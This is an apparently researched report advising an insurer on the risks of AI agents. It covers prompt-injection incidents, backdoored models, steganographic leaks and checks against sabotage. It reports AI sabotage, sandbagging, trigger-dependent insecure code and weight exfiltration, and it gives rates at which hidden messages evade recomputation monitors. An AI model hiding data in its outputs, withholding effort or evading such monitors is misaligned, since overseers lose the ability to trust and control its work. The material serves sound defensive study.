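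The attackers in the Drift case did not have to deceive a model, so a customer could not have learned about this risk by testing the chatbot. In SilentCall, by contrast, the harmful instruction is in the model's weights, so no outsider has to send anything. In EchoLeak, the instruction arrived in an email, and even an honest model could have followed it.

### Six defenses and what they cost

The defenses below work even if the customer cannot find out what is wrong with the model. This section includes the preservation order because the insurer would have lost control of its data in that case too.

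| Defense | Would probably have stopped | Would have reduced the harm from | Main cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send less data | None | The preservation order, EchoLeak, Drift | The agent may miss a fact that matters |
| Replace identifiers | None | The preservation order, EchoLeak | The agent can't connect a person's records |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | SilentCall, if the agent never holds them; much of Drift | EchoLeak | Searches across many files need separate approval |
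| Listed destinations only | SilentCall | Drift, if Salesforce had applied a list | No open web browsing |
| Separate reading from sending | SilentCall, EchoLeak | None | People or templates must write outgoing messages |
| Logs outside the vendor's control | None | SilentCall, EchoLeak and Drift, through faster discovery | Another sensitive archive to protect |

**Sending less data** comes first because it reduces what any thief can take, including kinds of thief the insurer hasn't thought of. For a wrist claim, the harness can send only the pages of the medical record that concern the wrist and leave out the other forty. One of the omitted pages might mention an old fracture that changes the payment, so the insurer can let the agent request more pages, with a reason that goes into the log, and watch for requests that don't fit the claim.

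**Replacing identifiers** means the harness swaps names and numbers for placeholders before the text leaves, and puts the real ones back when the answer returns. Only the insurer holds the list that matches placeholders to the originals. It can replace the identifiers on its own computers with a tool such as Privacy Filter, an open-weight model for masking personal data that OpenAI released in April 2026.

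No such tool catches everything. If the insurer processes 5,000 claims a month with 40 identifiers in each, a tool that misses 1% lets through 2,000 identifiers a month. Placeholders don't make a file anonymous, since an unusual injury and a small town may be enough to identify someone. But they also protect against some backdoors, because one triggered by a clinic's name can't activate if the agent sees "Clinic 4" instead.

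Each **credential** should open only one claims file, allow only the actions the task needs, and expire when the task ends. In the Drift case, each token opened a large store of records, and the thieves had about ten days to use them. Tokens that expired within an hour would have been much less useful to them, although thieves who still had access to the vendor's systems might have collected new ones. Having the system that holds the records accept credentials only from known network addresses also helps.

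Ideally, the agent never sees a credential. The harness can attach it after the model asks for a document, so a SilentCall model has no credential to upload. This is harder with coding agents, which often run on machines where keys are stored in ordinary files. The insurer also gives up some convenience, because an agent that can open only one file can't check whether the same claimant filed three similar claims last year.

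**Egress control** limits where the agent's machine may send data. The list of permitted destinations has to be exact. A list that allowed only the insurer's own account on Amazon's storage service, rather than the whole service, would have blocked SilentCall's upload to another account there. EchoLeak got past a list of this kind because its image request went to an approved Microsoft address, which forwarded it to the attacker. The insurer should therefore also stop its software from automatically loading images and links in an agent's answers.

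A list of approved destinations on the insurer's network would not have stopped the Drift theft, because the records left from Salesforce's computers. Claims agents can work with a short list, but coding agents regularly need new software libraries, so the insurer would have to copy approved ones to its own server. An agent can still send secrets to an approved destination by hiding them in output that looks ordinary.

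**Separating agents** divides up the abilities that made EchoLeak possible, when one assistant could read a stranger's email, open confidential documents and cause a message to leave. The insurer could have one agent read the claims file but give it no way to contact anyone outside. A second agent would write to the claimant after receiving only a short form with a payment amount and a reason chosen from a list. A planted instruction could still make the first agent recommend the wrong amount, but it couldn't make either agent send out the medical report.

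The form can't have a free-text box, because the first agent could put the report in it. Without one, the letters are less personal, and a claims handler would have to write to claimants whose situation doesn't fit the list. The separation also doesn't keep data from the vendor of a hosted model, because the first agent sends the vendor everything it reads.

**Logs** don't prevent theft, but the insurer needs them to find out what it has lost. A SilentCall agent hides the upload in its answer, but a log written by the harness would show it. In the Drift case, the thieves deleted traces of their queries, but Salesforce's logs survived, and victims could use them to work out which records had been taken. The insurer should copy vendors' logs promptly. OpenAI, for instance, keeps the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days, and the customer is responsible for downloading them. Logs can contain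 medical reports, so recording which document the agent opened and where it sent data is safer than storing a second copy of the full text.

### One claims file, before and after

Suppose the insurer sends the whole broken-wrist file to a hosted model. The table lists all the data that leaves its systems now, and what would leave after the insurer has removed and replaced what it can.

| Item | Leaves before | Leaves after |
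|---|---|---|
| Claimant's name | Yes | "Claimant A" |
| Address, phone number and email | Yes | Nothing |
| Date of birth | Yes | Age in years |
| Policy number | Yes | A random reference for this task |
| Bank account | Yes | Nothing |
| Date and place of the accident | Yes | "Day 212 of the policy, in a shop" |
| Claimant's account of the accident | Yes | The same text with names and places replaced |
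| Witnesses' names and contact details | Yes | "Witness 1" |
| Hospital, doctor and patient number | Yes | "Hospital 4" |
| Diagnosis and treatment of the wrist | Yes | The same |
| Rest of the medical history | Yes | Earlier injuries to the same arm |
| X-ray images | Yes | The radiologist's written finding |
| Employer and salary | Yes | Earnings lost |
| Receipts | Yes | Amounts and types of expense |
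| Earlier claims | Yes | Whether one concerned the same injury |
| Claims handler's name and notes | Yes | Nothing |
| Policy wording | Yes | The clauses on injuries |
| Insurer's standing instructions | Yes | The same, without the thresholds for fraud checks |
| Insurer's account, and the time and size of each request | Yes | The same |

The vendor also sees the summary and the recommended payment in both cases, because its computers produce them, but afterwards they refer only to Claimant A. Once a claims handler has approved the amount, the insurer's own payment system looks up the name and the bank account, so neither the model nor the agent needs them.

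Some work has to move back to the insurer. An ordinary program on its own computers can check whether the policy covered the date of the accident and whether the same bank account appears in other claims. The insurer should also run the AI worker on old claims with and without the removed fields. If accuracy falls from 97% to 96% without them, the AI worker makes one more wrong recommendation in every hundred claims. Restoring the fields one at a time would show which ones it needs.

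The diagnosis will nearly always be one of those, and a placeholder can't replace it. If the insurer can't accept that a vendor might keep the diagnosis for 30 days, or for two years after a false alarm, it should give that claim to a person or to a model on its own machines.

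## Hidden messages in ordinary-looking output

If the insurer runs the model on its own machines, the vendor no longer sees the diagnosis, but the model's letters still go out to claimants. A compromised model could in principle write a letter about a broken wrist that also contains a password, readable only by someone who knows the code. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking output is called steganography. A list of permitted destinations wouldn't stop it, because the letter goes to its intended recipient. Unlike SilentCall, this attack would involve no suspicious tool call for the harness to block.

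### When the threat matters

Hidden messages are useful to an attacker who can't see the model's inputs but will see some of its outputs. This attacker could be the developer of a model that the insurer runs itself, a stranger who repackaged an open-weight model, or an outsider who poisoned a hosted model's training data without getting into the vendor's computers. An intruder who has altered the software that runs the model could also use them. The vendor of a hosted model doesn't need them, because it can already read the prompts.

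The output also has to reach the attacker. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who sends a company an innocent email and waits for the compromised model to write the reply, or who reads the company's published reports. A fraudster could get a letter from the insurer by filing a small claim. Claims summaries are safer because they normally stay inside the insurer, but an employee who attaches a summary containing a hidden message to a support ticket sends it to the vendor.

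### Fifty years of theory

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. If the program does bad work, the customer has the wrong outputs as evidence, but if it leaks data, there is generally no sign of it.

One of the leaks on Lampson's list is the program's bill, which the owner has to see. The amount can carry information, but restricting the bill's form reduces this to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). To reduce it to zero, the customer would have to set the bill, as with a purchase order that the seller can only accept or refuse. The insurer can't do this with letters, since it wouldn't need an AI worker if it already knew the exact wording. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggests the less demanding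 option of limiting how much information each channel can carry.

The standard picture of steganography comes from Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 imagined two prisoners planning an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter, so they must hide the plan in innocent text. Here the prisoners are the AI worker and the attacker, and the warden is the insurer. Unlike a real warden, the insurer has the advantage of deciding what the AI worker knows.

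Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test between ordinary text, C, and text with a hidden message, S. The hiding is secure if the relative entropy between the two distributions is small:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)} \le \varepsilon$$

If ε is zero, every text is exactly as likely with a hidden message as without one, and no test can tell them apart. If ε is small but not zero, the warden learns very little from one letter and more from many. The definition implies that a warden who never raises a false alarm must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). At ε = 0.01, a warden who judges each letter separately misses at least 99.3% of hidden messages. Over 1,000 independent letters, the divergences add up to 10 and the minimum probability of a miss falls to 0.1%, so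 a warden who judges all the letters together might catch nearly every sender.

Checking for longer won't always expose a hidden message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2002 theorem that, if basic cryptography works at all, some method of hiding messages will fool any test a computer can run efficiently. That method may be too slow to use.

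### How much ordinary text can carry

Text has room for a hidden message because there is usually more than one good way to write it. If two words fit equally well, the choice between them can carry one bit. If one word has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the choice can carry only 0.47 bits on average without changing how often each appears. The general limit is the entropy of the model's choice, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token:

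$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A careful sender uses much less than this. At one hidden bit per hundred tokens, the insurer's 10 million tokens a month would carry 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, which is roughly 2,000 words of plain text.

| What the attacker wants | Size | Outputs of 1,000 tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-digit account number | 53 bits | 6 |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 bits | 26 |
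| A one-page claims summary, uncompressed | About 36,000 bits | 3,600, or 11 days of the insurer's work |
| One gigabyte of claims files | 8 billion bits | 800 million, or about 6,700 years of work |

Hidden messages are far too slow for stealing data in bulk, but they are fast enough for stealing a key or a password. A key would take 26 outputs, which the AI worker produces in about two hours if it works around the clock. The attacker would have to receive all 26, but could then use the key to fetch the gigabyte some other way.

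### What models reveal when nobody asks them to

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused to give the number when asked directly, but the researchers could often work it out from the models' answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. They did this with a separate decoder for each model, trained on the model's answers when it had been given other numbers.

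The decoder recovered every two-digit number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus. With eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of individual digits recovered, compared with 10% by chance. On GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoder did no better than chance on numbers with four or more digits.

Fairoze and colleagues think that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, and that its absence reveals the number. These models probably weren't sending messages. Stricter instructions can make the leak worse. On Opus, the decoder did no better than chance when the instruction was terse, but got 64% of the digits right when the instruction was long and emphatic.

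The figures assume the best case for an attacker, who knows the length of the secret, can query the same model beforehand, and chooses the requests that leak most. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing, which suggests that claims letters would leak little. In a second experiment, a classifier read Opus's routine writing and guessed whether a fact about the user, such as a health condition, was in the context. For a single invented user, it detected 64% of the facts that were there and wrongly reported 32% of those that weren't. Keeping a secret out of the context is safer than telling the model not to reveal it.

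Models sometimes also use odd wording in their reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) give an example from OpenAI's o3 in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* and say it is unclear whether the wording is a code or harmless.

### What they can do when instructed or trained

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told three small commercial models to hide private messages in answers to ordinary requests, and gave them rules for doing so. In 706 of the 7,200 answers, a checking program found the message in a pattern the instructions had not specified. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 675 of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 23, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight.

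The models' ability to read hidden messages differed just as much. Given the same 158 texts and the rule, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. Gemini may have guessed some of them, because when the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, it still returned the original message for 44. So if an insurer has one model search another's letters for hidden messages and it finds none, the insurer learns little.

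Training makes the hiding more reliable. Meier and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters to hide a four-letter secret (32 bits) in the first 32 tokens of an answer. This rate of one bit per token is a hundred times the rate assumed in the table. The researchers recovered the whole secret 87% of the time when the better model answered requests it had seen in training. On new requests, the two models' rates ranged from 52% to 60%.

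The secret normally appeared in a labeled place at the start of the request. When the researchers buried it in a long text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%; guessing would get 50%. If the errors were independent, the attacker would get all 32 bits right in only about one answer in 57,000. To work on claims files, which are long texts, the attack would need more training or many answers with the same secret. Annotators who knew that some answers were compromised sorted them correctly about 80% of the time, helped by odd spellings and capital letters. A claims handler who isn't looking for such signs would probably do worse.

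The benchmark *StegoBench* tested models on 18 published methods of hiding text. Models learned the methods that depend on individual word choices but were far less reliable at those that require controlling the structure or statistics of a whole text. Larger models were often no better than small ones, so choosing a small model does not protect the customer.

A related effect, which researchers reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning, passes on traits instead of messages. For example, one model is instructed to be obsessed with cats and writes lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes becomes fond of cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect has appeared in OpenAI, Qwen and Gemma models, and attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This matters if the insurer ever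 trains its own model on the AI worker's output, because removing suspicious words from the training data might not remove the trait.

### Why detection is hard without the code

Cachin's test assumes that the warden knows what ordinary text looks like. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for a model's written reasoning, because collecting innocent examples requires knowing which ones are innocent. They propose comparing how useful a text is to two agents of similar ability, a Receiver that may know the code and a Sentinel that doesn't:

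$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

Each I is how much an agent's results improve when it can see the text. If the text raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points. The gap is 30 points, so three-quarters of the Receiver's gain is available only to the agent that knows the code.

The insurer could use this to check whether the agent that reads claims files is passing hidden hints to the agent that writes letters. It would need a trustworthy Sentinel about as capable as the letter-writing agent, or a difference in skill would look like a code. The method doesn't help with a letter to a fraudster, because the insurer can't test the fraudster.

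### Rewriting and retraining

A second model can rewrite each letter before it is sent, to disrupt any message hidden in the wording. Wartime postal censors in the United States rephrased telegrams for the same reason. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the original wording was a code.

Each token the rewrite replaces has a 50% chance of corrupting a bit of a secret hidden with Meier and colleagues' method. If the rewrite replaces 16 of the 32 tokens that carry a secret, the attacker reads it correctly once in 65,536 tries. Adding or reordering words damages the secret even more. But the rewrite has to be thorough, because a model can repeat the secret throughout a letter, and the attacker can read it from a single unchanged stretch. Attackers can also design codes that survive rewriting,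 for example by encoding the secret in the letter's content. The second model should come from a different source, and somebody has to check that it hasn't changed what the letter promises to pay.

Retraining also worked well on these models. After about 1,500 clean examples, the researchers could no longer recover any complete secret, and after 7,000 the output was no better than guessing. Meier and colleagues expect that attackers could make the behavior harder to remove. As with a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know, the insurer couldn't confirm that the retraining had worked.

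### Fixed formats, fewer secrets and fewer recipients

A fixed output format limits how much hidden data each output can carry, however clever the code is. Suppose the form that the insurer's reading agent fills in allows a payment of up to $10,000, to the cent, and one of 16 reasons. Together these can carry about 24 bits per claim, so leaking a 256-bit key would take 11 claims. Now suppose the insurer rounds payments to the nearest $50 and a handler would question any amount more than $100 from the right one. The model can then choose among only five amounts, which carry 2.3 bits. If the handler also checks the reason, leaking the key takes 111 claims.

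Like Lampson's restricted bill, a fixed form limits how much hidden information a letter can carry but never reduces it to zero. Code changes don't fit on a form, so they can't be restricted this way. The time a letter goes out can also carry information, so the harness should release letters on a fixed schedule. A strict format can also interfere with hiding messages. On a test of following precise instructions, the scores of Meier and colleagues' compromised models fell by up to 19% and 55%.

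Limits on volume are weaker on their own. If each claimant gets at most three letters of 300 tokens, the letters can hide nine bits at the slow rate of 0.01 bits per token, but 900 bits at one bit per token, which is enough for three 256-bit keys. Even at the slow rate, a gang with 29 claims could assemble a whole key. The insurer can't limit who receives published reports and public code.

Credentials that open only one claims file help more, because the claimant can then learn little from a hidden message that they don't already know, apart from the insurer's internal notes. This works only if the agent carries nothing over from other files. Lampson likewise required a confined program to have no memory between calls. A harness that saves notes from earlier tasks breaks this rule.

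### Recomputing the output

A model picks its tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value, called the seed. Somebody with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same text. Rinberg and colleagues use this to look for token choices that the seed doesn't explain. Their system logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted machine recomputes a random sample of the answers. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because a model can process a finished text all at once.

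The match is never perfect, since chips round numbers slightly differently and rounding can decide a near-tie between two tokens. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. If each of these offers two choices, a hidden message can carry at most about 0.02 bits per token, or 25 kilobytes a month for the insurer. The researchers wanted to protect a vendor's weights, and they estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. A key is small enough to be sent out within the monthly limit.

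Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, try to catch slower leaks by adding up weak evidence over many answers. In simplified form, the evidence after J answers is:

$$M_J = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \bigl(1 + \lambda_j (A_j - q)\bigr)$$

Aⱼ is 1 if answer j contains a mismatch above a set size and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor uses trusted traffic to estimate q, an upper limit on how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λⱼ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5, the highest value the method allows for that q. Each suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and each clean one halves it. The alarm sounds at 200, so four suspicious answers in a row would set it off. The full method averages seven such scores, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the software and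 the kind of prompts stay the same.

The monitor caught attackers who didn't know the seed in every simulated run, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed could hide messages in the choice between nearly tied tokens. The table shows how often the monitor caught these attackers within 250 answers at three message rates, measured in bits per token.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest |
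|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

Honest copies of the last two models disagreed with each other more often, which made the attacker harder to detect. At around 0.01 bits per token, the monitor missed nearly everything. At that rate, the attacker can leak a key in only 26 of the insurer's outputs.

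Recomputing also catches only some attackers. It can expose an intruder who has altered the software that runs the model, as attestation is meant to do. But Rinberg and colleagues note that it gives no protection if the model itself is meant to leak. A model trained to hide secrets in its output would make the same choices on the trusted machine, so the check would find no mismatch. If the insurer downloaded a repackaged model, it could recompute the answers with the original developer's weights instead. Honest compression or fine-tuning also changes many choices, though, and a hidden message could pass as one of those changes.

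## Checking the work for sabotage

A fixed form leaves little room for a hidden message, but an AI worker can still deliberately enter the wrong payment on it. The worker can also plant a flaw in code that never leaves the insurer's servers. The insurer has to check the work to find this kind of harm.

### Three forms of sabotage that look like mistakes

Suppose the AI worker updates the insurer's website and leaves out the check that a customer owns the claim they ask to see. Anyone with an account can then read other people's claims by changing a number in the web address. Human programmers make this mistake too, and the code looks the same whether or not the omission was deliberate, so most of the evidence about intent is outside the code. It would be suspicious if the AI worker had included the check in 50 similar places, or if somebody used the gap the day after it appeared.

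A skewed recommendation is even harder to see in a single file. Suppose the AI worker's payments typically differ from a careful handler's by $500 in either direction, and it adds an average of $100 to payments for one clinic. The clinic appears in 50 claims a month, so after four months the insurer has 200 to compare. The average of 200 differences typically varies by only about $35 by chance (500 divided by the square root of 200), so an excess of $100 would stand out. But if the insurer makes this comparison for 100 clinics that the worker doesn't favor, it has about a one-in-five chance of finding an excess that large for at least one of them.

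The third form is withheld effort, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI worker might skim the files from one region, or overlook one type of fraud. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists examples from research work, such as buggy code, slow experiments and unpromising ideas. Each is easy to do and to excuse. A customer can detect withheld effort only by showing that the model does better on equally hard work about something else.

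Even when a model clearly misbehaves, the reason may be unclear. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, put Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, many of them because of "overeagerness", meaning that the models got too absorbed in a role or a goal. Because the researchers designed the jobs to tempt the models, the insurer can't use this rate to estimate how often sabotage occurs in claims work.

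### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

One commercial model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote less secure code for some customers than for others. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test by the security company CrowdStrike, which ran the open-weight model directly so that no filter in DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 unrelated descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent each combination five times, 30,250 requests in total, and an AI judge rated the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also rated, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

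When the customer was not described, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but that is relative to the 19% baseline; the difference is 8.2 percentage points. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

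In a follow-up, the model built a website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page and see the members' data. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. The websites the model built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

Chance could explain part of the Tibet figure. Each description had only 250 answers, so a rate of 19% would typically vary by up to 2.5 points. The highest of 120 such rates could easily be six points above the average even if the descriptions had no effect. But chance doesn't explain why the words that stood out were ones the Chinese government considers sensitive. These words may also have affected the judge's ratings if they appeared in the code.

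Even if the effect is real, it may not be intentional. CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected the code it writes. The researchers connect this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others.

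A customer in Tibet would have had trouble noticing this. The customer would have found flaws in about 27 of every 100 pieces of code and, without a comparison, might have concluded that the model was mediocre at programming. The model's refusals were much easier to notice. It declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time.

The insurer can run the same kind of comparison by giving the AI worker coding tasks with and without the insurer's name, country and line of business. It would need about 400 tasks of each kind, costing roughly $13,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for Tibet. The comparison tests only the words the insurer thinks to vary, so it could still miss a planted trigger.

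### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic has published several assessments of whether its models might commit sabotage on their own initiative. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report on Claude Opus 4.6 considered eight ways the model could help cause a catastrophe and judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible". For each of these ways, the table adds the closest equivalent at the insurer.

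| Pathway | How much Anthropic relies on monitoring | Closest equivalent at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding effort on safety research | Weak | Careless work on selected claims |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Moderate | One damaging code change |
| Planting security holes for later models to use | Moderate | A gap in the login check |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Bad examples, if the insurer trains a model on the AI worker's output |
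| Copying its weights out and running elsewhere | Moderate | Theft of an installed model's weights |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Weak | An agent that keeps working after its task ends |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | None |
| Skewing decisions in governments | Weak | Skewed payment recommendations |

Anthropic rates monitoring as a weak safeguard against withheld effort and skewed decisions, the two pathways most like sabotage of claims work. For both, Anthropic relies mainly on its finding that the model probably has no motive. A model that holds back effort might not mention it in its reasoning, so a monitor would have nothing to find.

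Anthropic is more confident that the model has no dangerous goal across all its work than that it never misbehaves in unusual situations. It expects narrow bad behavior, such as a backdoor from poisoned data, "to be especially difficult to catch". Inside the company, an automated monitor checked at least 10% of most users' prompts to its coding agent, and a person had to review code before it entered a shared codebase. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For outside customers, Anthropic says it has no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary ways for users and researchers to report problems, so the insurer can't assume that anyone at Anthropic is looking for sabotage in the insurer's claims.

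The judgment also concerns much larger harms than those the insurer faces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers all its models, uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. An AI worker could cost an insurer $50 million without contradicting a "very low" rating. The report on Opus 4.6 also excludes cases where deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central role, so its rating doesn't cover an employee who tampers with the model to defraud an insurer.

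Anthropic gave METR, which evaluates AI models independently, an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall rating but found several of the supporting arguments weak. METR's main concern was that the model might recognize tests and behave better during them. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

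METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against dramatic misbehavior but weaker evidence against quiet sabotage, because customers would have had to notice the sabotage themselves.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the latest in the series. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. It considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from its own, but considers the risk from customers' use only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One limitation it lists is that some misbehavior in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

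METR has reviewed two parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the part closest to sabotage. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its November review of another part of the report, about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This shows that a reviewer with good access can disagree with a vendor about whether its models have crossed a warning threshold, though it isn't evidence of sabotage.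 Customers can't check most of the reasons for METR's view of Anthropic's progress because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How often audits find planted problems

Anthropic has tested its own audits on models with deliberately planted problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Because the test included only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%.

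In an earlier exercise that Anthropic describes, an AI auditor working alone looked for odd behavior that researchers had induced in a model with hidden instructions. It found the behavior in 7 of 10 cases. In one of the three it missed, the model withheld effort on research, which an auditor could mistake for a lack of ability.

These auditors could question the model as much as they liked, whereas the insurer's reviewers mostly see finished work. A test called SHADE-Arena is closer to the reviewers' situation. In it, a model tries to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watches and the model appears to do only its main task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% of the time when the model had no written reasoning. The monitor didn't necessarily catch the other 82% of attempts in the first case, because they include those where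 the model failed at the side task. Anthropic doesn't consider these results strong evidence, and newer models may well be better at hiding what they do.

Detection rates from such studies don't apply to the insurer's own staff, because the rate depends on the reviewers' skill, their workload and the kind of flaw. The insurer can measure its reviewers' detection rate by adding 40 tasks with known flaws to their queue, without telling them which ones. If they find 20, their detection rate is probably between 35% and 65%. The planted flaws should include some that favor a particular clinic, and somebody must remove the flawed code before it goes into use.

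### What reviewing 5% of the work can find

Suppose somebody sabotages 10 of the insurer's 10,000 tasks each month. Reviewers check a random 5% of the work and notice the defect in half of the sabotaged tasks they see. The formula for noticing a substituted model also gives the chance that they catch at least one, with r as the share they review, c as the share of defects they notice and k as the number of sabotaged tasks:

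$$P(\text{at least one catch}) = 1 - (1 - rc)^k$$

The value of rc is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. With 10 sabotaged tasks in a month, the chance of catching at least one is 22%. Over six months, with 60 sabotaged tasks, it rises to 78%. The 500 monthly reviews take 250 hours at half an hour each.

But catching sabotage in this calculation means only that a reviewer notices the defect, whether or not they recognize it as deliberate. If sabotage looks the same as the 200 accidental errors a month assumed earlier, the chance that any given defect is sabotage is 10 in 210, or less than 5%. In six months, the reviewers would find about 30 accidental defects and one or two sabotaged ones, and would probably treat them all as mistakes.

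The reviewers can do better if they record who gained from each defect. Suppose all the sabotage favors one clinic, which appears in 2% of tasks. About two of the defects found in six months would involve this clinic, compared with an expected 0.6 if it were honest. An honest clinic would have two or more about 12% of the time, so this is reason to investigate but not to accuse anyone. The insurer could then review all 200 of the clinic's tasks from one month. At the same detection rate, the reviewers would find about seven defects, compared with two at an honest clinic. If honest mistakes are equally likely to be overpayments or underpayments, about six of the seven would be overpayments.

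The insurer should wait until the AI worker has finished its tasks before choosing which ones to review. A model that can tell in advance which tasks the insurer will check could behave well on those and sabotage the rest.

Random sampling is unsuitable where a single flaw could do great harm. If an attacker plants one flaw in the insurer's code, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing it in the code they check, a 5% review has a 2.5% chance of catching it. The insurer should therefore have an expert review every change that affects logins, payments or access to claims files. This would raise the chance of catching a flaw in those changes to 50%, or to 75% with two reviewers who don't tend to miss the same things.

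### Tests, experts, a second vendor and AI reviewers

| Check | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Code that breaks a function the insurer has specified | Flaws nobody wrote a test for | Writing the tests and keeping some of them secret |
| Expert review | Payments and designs that make no sense | Subtle flaws, especially under time pressure | Staff time |
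| Same task given to another vendor's model | Skewed recommendations and withheld effort | Mistakes that both models make | Paying twice, and sending data to another company |
| AI reviewer | Known kinds of cheating, across all the work | Problems it shares with the AI worker | False alarms, and people to check them |

Giving the same tasks to a second vendor's model works well for claims, because the insurer can compare the two recommended payments automatically. Suppose the second model repeats 1,000 randomly chosen tasks a month, at a cost of about $17,000. If it gets 90% of the sabotaged tasks right and a handler settles every disagreement correctly, the insurer has a 61% chance of catching at least one sabotaged task in a month. If each model makes honest errors on 2% of tasks, those errors would cause about 40 disagreements a month, which would take a handler about 20 hours to settle.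 Differences of judgment would cause more disagreements.

A second model also helps to detect withheld effort. If the AI worker assesses 97% of other claims correctly but only 90% of burn injury claims, burns may be harder to assess. If another vendor's model gets 97% of both right, the insurer has a reason to investigate.

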